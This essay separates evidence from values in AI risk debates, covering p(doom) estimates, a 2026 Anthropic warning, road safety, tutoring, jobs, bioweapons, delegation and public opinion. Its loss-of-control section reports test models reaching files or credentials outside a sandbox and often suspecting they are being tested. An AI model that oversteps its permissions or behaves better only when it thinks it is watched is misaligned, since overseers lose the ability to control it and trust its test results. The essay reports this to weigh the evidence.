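# Are the threats from AI judged subjectively? Telling evidence from values in the reasons to embrace or fear AI

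## What does it mean to say that a risk is judged subjectively?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to require human intelligence, such as writing, programming and planning. Some of the people who build it warn that more capable versions could kill everyone. Others, looking at the same systems, think the danger is small or manageable. Their estimates differ widely. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

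People use the word "subjective" for at least four different things, and only one of them is a defect in a judgement. Calling the threats from AI subjective is therefore not enough to show that arguing about them is pointless.

Risk researchers have disagreed about this for decades. In *Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2010) describes one camp that thinks physical facts determine how large a risk is, and another that thinks societies construct risks, whatever the physical facts. Hansson rejects both views and concludes that risk is "both fact-laden and value-laden". *Science, Values, & Risk* describes and challenges a cruder version of the dispute, in which experts are said to know the real risks while the public has perceptions that are "subjective, often hypothetical, emotional, foolish, and irrational". Listing "subjective" alongside "foolish" wrongly suggests that one implies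 the other.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Hansson distinguishes the probability of an unwanted event from its expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity, often the number of deaths. Risk analysts usually mean the expectation value. So when two people call AI "high risk", one may mean that harm is likely and the other that it is unlikely but would be enormous.

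### Four senses of "subjective"

A judgement may be subjective simply because it is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Engineers can count how often a familiar component fails and use that frequency, but for a new type of component they have to rely on expert estimates. Nobody can count how often civilisations have survived the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), so every probability on that subject is a credence. One such credence is informally called p(doom), which is how likely someone thinks it is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. Some people also count humanity's loss of control over society, so a p(doom) means little without its definition and time limit.

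Uncertainty can come from randomness or from ignorance. With a fair die it comes from the throw, and even someone who knows the die perfectly cannot do better than one in six. Hansson's example of ignorance is a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. The snake has no poison, so there is no risk of poisoning, and a field guide would end the uncertainty. A p(doom) mostly measures ignorance, and some people prefer to give it as a range rather than a single number.

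Axios is right that no scientific method can determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, if that means a method like counting failed components. But evidence can still support some credences better than others. Holding a credence is not wrong in itself, though a person can be faulted for being careless with the evidence. People also don't have to defer to the experts' figure. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that experts have made mistakes before, and that a rational person allows for more of them. For someone outside the field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk.

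People also call a judgement subjective when it is a *value judgement*, a view about what is good, bad, fair or worth its price. Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty, shows where such judgements come in. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here o stands for a possible outcome, P_A(o) for the probability of that outcome if the person does A, and U(o) for how valuable the outcome is. The sign Σ means that we multiply each outcome's probability by its value and add up the results. The probabilities are about the world, while U is about what matters. On this theory, a rational person picks the act with the highest total.

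The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the walker values staying dry while carrying the umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry without the umbrella at 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. A second walker minds the rain less and values the same outcomes at 4, 2 and 8. Taking the umbrella then scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so this walker leaves it. The two walkers agree on the chance of rain and rank the outcomes in the same order, but they reach opposite decisions because they differ over how large the gaps between the outcomes are.

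Neither walker has made a mistake. They could not have avoided the value judgement by studying the weather harder, because a probability alone is not enough to decide what to do. For the same reason, a verdict on AI is not flawed just because it involves values. This does not make values mere taste. Many theorists read U as personal preference, but the philosopher John Broome reads it as objective betterness, so a person could be wrong about it. Expected utility theory also has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges to it, including imprecise probabilities and goods that are hard to compare. Someone who doubts the rule for combining P and U can still find it useful to ask which of the two a disagreement concerns.

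A judgement can also be subjective through *distortion*, which happens when something moves the judgement without bearing on whether the claim is true. Money, fear and enthusiasm can all do this. For example, a shareholder may talk down a danger because admitting it would be expensive, and an employee may talk it up because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. People usually mean distortion when they say "that's just subjective" as a reproach, and here the reproach is fair, since the person's P has shifted without any change in the evidence.

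People can be afraid of a risk and still judge it correctly, since good evidence of danger ought to frighten them. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, similarly argues that every description of a risk involves value judgements and emotions, but that analysts should still keep objectivity as an ideal. Distorted beliefs about risk can also matter in themselves. *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* starts from the psychological evidence that people's perceptions of risk are biased, but finds that a government concerned with welfare cannot ignore them, partly because dread is itself a form of suffering.

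Finally, a judgement can be right for one person and wrong for another because their *exposure* differs. In Bernoulli's classic example from 1738, a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. It returns 10,000 on average, so a rich man can sensibly buy it. A pauper would be foolish to, because each ducat matters far more to someone who has few. The two men may agree about everything, including what is worth having in life. Unlike the two walkers, each would give the other's answer if he were in the other's place.

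Much talk about AI and work concerns risks that differ from person to person. Automation that makes a country richer on average may be good news for a shareholder and a disaster for a worker whose trade it replaces, so "AI threatens my livelihood" can be true of the worker but not the shareholder. People can differ less in this way when the harm would reach everybody, as extinction would, though they may still differ in how much they stand to gain from AI in the meantime.

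### Five kinds of claim

A judgment about AI usually rests on several claims, some of which may be subjective and others not. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analyzed the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast and sorted the premises into five kinds. The examples below paraphrase LeCun, Yampolskiy, Sam Altman (the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT) and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman.

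| Kind of claim | Typical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact (past or present) | X is or was the case | Throughout history, countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs (LeCun) |
| Forecast | X will happen | AI will eliminate some jobs, enhance others and create new ones (Altman) |
| Causal claim | X leads to or prevents Y | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages from other AIs, as a spam filter does (LeCun) |
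| Definition | X counts as Y | Controlling superintelligence for good amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) |
| Evaluation | X is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable to interaction with an AI (Huberman) |

We can assign credences to the claims in the first three rows. Someone can be 80% confident that AI assistants will block manipulation, then change their mind after learning more. Evaluations belong to U. Much of an argument can depend on its definitions. If permanent control of superintelligence really is like a perpetual motion machine, then it is impossible, and Yampolskiy has made most of his case. A critic who says that nobody needs *perpetual* safety, only safety that is good enough for long enough, is disputing the definition and can accept every fact.

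A single argument can combine several kinds of claim. LeCun's argument on the podcast joins the historical and causal claims in the table to a forecast that people's own assistants will be at least as smart as the AIs trying to persuade them, and to a further causal claim that breakthroughs spread too fast for any one actor to gain a lasting advantage. He concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. "Manageable" also implies an evaluation, that whatever risk is left over would be acceptable. Evaluations often go unstated like this. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42.5% of their evaluations unstated, compared with about 9% of their facts.

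### The warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values, replied in agreement. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and then giving a personal estimate, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports the same figure.

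Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill all humans by about September 2036 above 10%. That is a lower bound, so someone who thinks the chance is 11% could have written the same sentence as someone who thinks it is 60%. The forecast is also about systems that do not exist yet. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about later ones that could improve themselves. The forecast therefore depends on a causal claim that such systems, if built before anyone knows how to align them, could lead to everyone's death. Hubinger supported this with a claim about the present, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one.

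Hubinger's definition, "kill all humans", is stricter than most. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who joined in that night, spoke of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Amodei's 25%, as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), was for things going "really, really badly". These figures are for different outcomes, so it would be a mistake to average them. The time limits also differ. Coxon's "end of the decade", which came with no probability, means about 2030, and Hubinger's "next decade" runs some six years longer. Even under Hubinger's definition, it is unclear whether a plague that terrorists designed with AI's help would count as AI killing all humans.

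Some critics suspected that the warning was distorted because Anthropic and OpenAI were hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours incumbents. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The theory fits Coxon poorly, since Coxon gave up Anthropic shares on leaving, as Forlini (2026) noted in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Coxon also said that executives tone their fears down for the press to sound sensible, in which case self-interest lowers the risk estimates they give in public. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for Hubinger, who stayed at the company. But a motive is only a reason to check a claim more carefully, and neither a motive nor Coxon's sacrifice settles whether the claim is true.

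Suppose Hubinger's number is correct. Should Anthropic stop? Hubinger's post contained no call to stop, and Forlini complained that Coxon gave the public nothing specific to act on, since Coxon mainly appealed to fellow AI researchers to consider calling for different conditions. In terms of the formula, Hubinger gave a lower bound for one P, the probability of extinction if AI development goes on roughly as it is. To decide, we also need the probability of extinction if Anthropic stops. Whether stopping would reduce the danger is a causal question. Coxon says the company keeps racing because it fears that others would build superintelligence less responsibly. If that fear is well founded, stopping alone might not reduce the danger at all.

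One also needs the U. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, but that agreement is too weak to settle the matter, as it was when both walkers agreed that getting wet was the worst outcome. The missing premise is that a one-in-ten chance of extinction is too great a risk to take for whatever AI would bring. Axios came close to stating it when it remarked that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison is powerful, but it relies on applying to AI the standard that people already apply to aircraft. Someone who thinks AI offers far more than a flight does, or that refusing it would itself do serious harm, can accept Hubinger's number and reject that standard.

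## Which reasons to embrace or fear AI can be checked, and which rest on values?

Hubinger's number became a reason to stop only when someone added a view about how much risk is worth taking. Milder reasons for welcoming or fearing AI also combine a factual claim with a value judgement. "Driverless cars crash less" is a factual claim, and it becomes a reason to welcome the cars only for someone who thinks fewer crashes are worth whatever else the cars bring. We can find the value judgement in a reason by asking what two people could still argue about if all the facts were settled. That part is subjective in the sense that it depends on values.

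The evidence for six common reasons to embrace or fear AI varies widely. Driverless cars have records from hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but there can be no record of human extinction.

### Safer roads

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in American cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 injury crashes avoided.

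A company has an interest in reporting a good safety record, so an outside check is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and scrapes too small for an ordinary driver to report. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The check is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage figures.

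On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction incident caused no collisions or injuries. It then stopped freeway rides in every market, the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted them in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

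The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles. Waymo also has too few miles to assess deaths separately. So the evidence is strong that the cars injure fewer people on city streets, but much weaker for freeways.

Even if more miles settled all this in Waymo's favour, people could still disagree about which drivers the cars should outperform. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, but someone might insist that a machine should match a sober, attentive driver before it carries strangers. People could also disagree about new kinds of harm. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That settles the question for someone who counts only injuries, but not for someone who thinks a company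 is responsible for the road worker its car hits in a way that it is not responsible for crashes it failed to prevent. Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

### Better learning

Optimists hope that AI will give every child a personal tutor, and pessimists fear that it will do the child's thinking. Researchers have tested both ideas in randomized trials, which choose by chance who gets the AI so that the groups should otherwise be alike. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.3 SD would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile.

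Studies from 2026 disagree about whether AI tools improve learning. In *Teaching with Gemini*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI (2026) asked teachers in Sierra Leone to use Google's AI tutor in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Among 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms, access raised scores by 0.258 standard deviations (SD). In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design their own AI tools and tested the students in exams without AI. Scores rose by 0.32 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be small. But *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at one American university by 0.37 SD. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools,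 where pupils seldom used the tutor, and found gains of only 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what the same practice software achieves without AI.

Li and colleagues think AI helped in their trial because instructors fitted it to their own classes, whereas earlier studies made everyone use the same tool. This is plausible, but their control classes had no such AI tool, so the trial did not compare instructors' designs with a standard one. The Sierra Leone pupils did gain from a standard tool, though their teachers planned the lessons around it. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, offer the broader explanation that a tutor's value depends on a structure that turns mistakes into chances to learn. If so, "AI improves learning" is true of some arrangements and false of others, and further trials can show which.

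No trial can determine what schools should aim for. Ghahramani (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that the pupils in Sierra Leone who were already strong in maths gained most. Someone who wants the highest average will welcome that result, while someone who thinks schools exist partly to narrow gaps will have reservations even if they accept the scores. Parents may also care whether a child learns to persist with a hard problem alone, and might accept slightly lower marks for it.

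### Jobs

The evidence on employment is less clear, because nobody can randomly assign AI to half of an economy. Researchers instead compare jobs where AI can do much of the work with jobs where it can do little. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

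The fall in both groups in Canada suggests a cause that affects both, such as a weak economy. This does not refute the American finding, because AI may have spread differently in the two countries. Even within the United States, a gap for young workers can exist without mass unemployment, as the title of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues indicates. Both studies describe what has happened so far, but people who fear or welcome AI argue fiercely over forecasts of what will happen to jobs.

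Even if everyone accepted the 19% figure and agreed that AI had caused all of it, they would still have to decide how bad it is. The losses fall on people trying to start a career, while the gains may reach customers as slightly cheaper services. Someone who adds up the money gained and lost may reach a different answer from someone who thinks paid work gives people skills and standing that money cannot replace, even if the government compensates every worker in full.

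### Biological weapons

Some people fear that an AI model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone, and gave them laboratory tasks like those needed to work with viruses. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

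This trial is better evidence than a quiz, because a model can answer questions well and still be little help to a novice in the lab. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The participants were also novices, so the results are little evidence of how much a trained biologist would gain.

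Above all, it tested models from mid-2025. The result would hold for later models if the novices failed for lack of manual skill, which no chatbot can supply, but not if the advice was wrong or hard to follow, since better models could fix that. Only a new trial can tell these explanations apart. Anthropic already treats a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for such weapons.

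If a new trial showed that AI doubles a novice's chance of success, from one in a million to two in a million, companies would still have to decide whether to block questions about viruses. Blocking them would also hinder students and vaccine researchers every day. How much of this hindrance to accept depends on how heavily one weighs a very rare disaster against frequent small losses, and on whether one thinks knowledge should be open unless someone proves it dangerous.

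### Losing control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against what people want and people can no longer correct or stop them. Developers test for early signs by putting a model in an artificial situation where it could break the rules. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

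Such tests can show that a current model sometimes oversteps its permissions, and that the rate differs greatly between versions. They are less informative about how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, then a low rate of bad behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. People can also switch off today's models, whereas a future model might be able to prevent them from doing so. Applying today's test results to that future model requires a further causal claim about how behaviour changes as capability grows.

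Nobody can observe extinction in advance or record it afterwards. If someone puts the chance at 10% by 2036 and humanity survives, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, since it gave survival a 90% chance. Humanity's record of surviving new technologies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because anyone able to look back at history will find that humanity has survived, however narrow the escapes were. Evidence about the steps that would lead to extinction can still raise or lower a p(doom).

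Even if people agreed on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, their values could still lead them to disagree about how bad it would be. Some people think extinction would be bad because about eight billion people would die. Others also count the loss of every later generation, which makes even a small chance look intolerable.

### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios' *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic answered that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's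 *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei also distinguished an AI that governs society from an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is useful because the passenger in a driverless car still chooses where to go. People routinely delegate tasks, for example to surgeons and autopilots, without thinking they have lost their freedom. But enough delegated tasks could add up to something like government. If an AI sets the interest rate, allocates hospital beds and drafts the budget, people may have little left to decide.

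Part of this dispute is factual. Researchers can measure whether an AI allocates hospital beds better than a committee does, once someone has defined "better". They can also study whether officials keep the skill and confidence to overrule a system that is usually right. Someone who opposes letting AI make decisions only because it might fail, or because people could not take the power back, should change their mind if those fears prove unfounded.

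Suppose the machine decides better by people's own standards, and people can take the power back at any time. They could still disagree about whether to hand over control. Some would say they should, because refusing means accepting worse outcomes, which in a hospital could include deaths the machine would have prevented. Others would say people are entitled to run their own affairs even when they run them badly. We already think this about individual adults, since a stranger isn't entitled to choose someone's career or spouse even if the stranger would choose better. A defender of AI decisions can reply that a bad marriage mostly hurts the couple, whereas bad government hurts people who never agreed to it. Measurement can't settle this disagreement, because we have already assumed the answers to everything that could be measured.

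### The six reasons compared

| Reason | What evidence can settle | Evidence by late 2026 | What rests on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes roads safer | Injuries per mile, compared with human drivers | Waymo: 82% fewer injury crashes on city streets. California has barred its cars from freeways | Which driver a machine must beat, and whether new kinds of harm count for more |
| AI helps or harms learning | Exam results with and without AI | Trials range from a gain of 0.32 SD to a loss of 0.37 SD | A higher average or smaller gaps, and what schooling is for |
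| AI takes jobs | Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations | A 19% gap for young Americans in the most exposed jobs. No broad effect in Canada | How to weigh concentrated losses, and whether work matters beyond pay |
| AI helps people make biological weapons | Success in the laboratory with and without AI | No significant help to novices from mid-2025 models. Later models remain open | How much useful science to give up to avoid a rare disaster |
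| People lose control of AI | How models behave in tests, and whether this predicts later models | Some overstepping in tests, by models that often suspect a test. No data on extinction | What extinction would cost, and what chance of it is tolerable |
| People hand decisions to AI | Whether AI decides better by an agreed standard, and whether people can take power back | AI leaders disagree in public. No measurement reaches the central question | Whether self-government is worth worse decisions |

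### An investor's case for embracing AI

Advocates rarely separate the reasons that can be checked from those that rest on values. Marc Andreessen co-founded a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In his 2023 essay for the firm, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argues that intelligence has produced nearly everything good in civilisation, that AI will multiply intelligence, and that the usual fears are mostly mistaken. He therefore calls building AI "a moral obligation", and he ends the essay by promising to back AI engineers.

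Many of the essay's claims can be checked, including some about the past. Andreessen writes that smarter people do better in almost every area of life, and that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. Statisticians can investigate both claims. The essay also says that living standards have risen about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. That is a factual claim too, but the answer depends heavily on how one prices goods that didn't exist in ancient times, such as antibiotics.

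The argument about jobs is a chain of causal claims: machines raise productivity, so prices fall, so people have money left over to buy new things, so employers need new workers. Economists can test each link. The argument ends with a forecast that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". One clear counterexample would refute this, but Andreessen adds the condition that the market must be free to work normally, which a defender could use to explain away almost any counterexample. The American gap for young workers would not refute the forecast, since Andreessen is talking about the total number of jobs.

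On extinction, Andreessen argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and he calls the fear of a murderous AI a "category error". His argument depends on what counts as a goal. If having a goal requires feeling a desire, he may be right, but that does little to answer people who worry about systems that steer reliably towards an outcome, as a chess program steers towards checkmate without wanting anything. Whether AI systems steer in that way, and towards what, can be tested.

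Andreessen accepts one of the usual fears, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He replies that existing laws and defensive uses of AI can contain the harm, which is a causal claim that events could refute. His greatest worry is that China will come to dominate AI. This worry combines a forecast with the judgement that China's vision of society is "much darker" than the West's, and no benchmark can test that judgement.

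Andreessen also calls the other side a cult and says that some of its members are "paid to be doomers". We can check who pays whom, but he concedes that impugning people's motives isn't enough. The same applies to anyone who impugns his motives as an investor.

Andreessen can easily conclude that developing AI is a moral obligation because he treats the chance of extinction as practically zero, which leaves nothing to weigh against the benefits. A reader who puts that chance at 10% could accept all his claims about medicine and wages and still not feel obliged. That reader would also have to believe that the benefits are worth a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone, and Andreessen never argues that they are.

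### A case for shutting AI down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the dangers of AI for over two decades, made the opposite case in *Time* the same year. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) argues that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under conditions like today's, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". In Yudkowsky's view, nobody knows how to make such an AI care about people, and it would have uses for the matter they are made of even if it didn't hate them.

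Several steps in this argument can be checked. Yudkowsky makes a claim about the present when he says the companies have no adequate plan for making such a system safe, and Hubinger said much the same of Anthropic in 2026. Yudkowsky also says engineers do not understand what happens inside their models. Researchers can test that by trying to predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The estimate that a solution could take about thirty years is a forecast, and a convincing solution before then would count against it.

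The claim that Yudkowsky's argument most depends on is harder to check. He thinks that humanity must succeed on the first real try, because a failure with a superhuman AI would leave nobody to learn from it. Critics answer that developers will get many earlier tries on weaker systems. Their answer depends largely on whether lessons from weak systems still hold for strong ones. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether safety methods that worked on one generation of models also work on the next. They cannot test the final step, to superhuman AI, without building the system that Yudkowsky wants to forbid.

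Andreessen complains that people who hold this view offer no testable hypothesis. The complaint is fair for the last step of their argument, but not for the earlier steps. It also applies to his own view, since nobody can test in advance whether a superhuman AI would be harmless.

Yudkowsky proposes an indefinite worldwide ban on training the largest models, which governments should enforce with airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war. Whether a ban would hold is a causal question, but the claim that preventing extinction matters more than preventing nuclear war is a value judgment. People who think continued AI development is likely to cause extinction can easily accept that judgment, because most people would prefer a war with survivors to a world without any. If the chance of extinction is 10%, supporting his proposal requires a much more contestable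 judgment about how much war is worth risking to avoid a danger that will probably never come.

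## Why do members of the public differ about AI?

Andreessen and Yudkowsky spent years working out their cases. Most people have not, but they still hold views about AI, which vary by party, country and age. Psychologists have several explanations. Some of these make the differences subjective, either because people value different things or because feelings or loyalties distort what they believe. Some differences may only reflect the fact that AI threatens certain people more than others.

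### How far apart people are

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American adults and finds more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Roser notes that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, which shrinks the share with a positive view. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm, so Pew's 9% leaves out many people who expect good things from AI.

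Quinnipiac also found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, because a person who puts the chance at 1% can sensibly be very concerned about it.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans in the US depends on the question asked. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The gap in Pew's survey is only seven points, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost none when it counted everyone who thinks AI is at least somewhat risky for society.

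| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85.2% | 84.2% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% | Pew, in Roser |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | YouGov |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |

Sampling may explain part of this. YouGov draws on a panel that anyone can join, and Roser leaves such polls out because they can be badly biased. But Democrats and Republicans can also agree that AI is risky while disagreeing about how serious the risk is, and only a question about the strongest answer would reveal that difference.

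Americans are more pessimistic about AI than most of the world. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, although people in Western countries worried a lot. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in every country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Kelley and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast in an earlier survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Americans, Canadians and Australians mostly expressed worry, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited.

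Fear does not keep people from using AI. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". But individuals who use AI often tend to trust it more and worry less. Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup does not know whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or people who are already comfortable with it use it more.

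### Dread and unfamiliarity

The oldest explanation grew out of a 1969 calculation by the engineer Chauncey Starr. He looked at the risks people already put up with and concluded that they accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones that others impose on them. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues thought it better to ask people directly. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) they had 76 people in Oregon, members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, handguns and nuclear power. The participants also rated the risks on nine qualities, such as whether people take them voluntarily and whether they kill people one at a time or in large numbers.

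This is the psychometric approach, which measures perceived risk with rating scales, much as psychologists measure personality. The nine qualities overlapped heavily, and in later work with more hazards, Slovic reduced a longer list to two main dimensions. A hazard scores high on *dread* if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and likely to harm people unfairly. It scores high on *unfamiliarity* if it is new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

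People can dread a hazard without overestimating how many people it kills in a typical year. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. But when asked for numbers, the League members estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They were worried that an unusually bad year would kill many more.

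Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this approach to AI, in a study that *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published the following year. They surveyed 1,100 Germans, chosen to match the population in age, gender and education, about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for how likely they were, how risky for the person answering, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the averages to a scale from −100 to +100. These are some of the results:

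| Within ten years, AI ... | Likely | Risky | Useful | Positive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps criminals who misuse it | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| administers justice | −29 | 65 | −26 | −43 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| drives cars independently | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
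| improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |

The participants rated AI judges as riskier than an AI that destroys humanity, even though they also thought AI judges less likely. They could not have reached that order by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the number of deaths it would cause. The ratings may only reflect haste, since half the participants finished the questionnaire in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues describe the answers as heuristic evaluations rather than thorough assessments. But the statements rated most risky also included AI that supervises private life and AI that determines warfare. Perhaps many people took "risky" to mean having power over them that they could not control, which is close to what Slovic means by dread. When asked for the main aim of governing AI, 45% of participants chose human control and supervision, while 13% chose transparency,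 the second most common answer.

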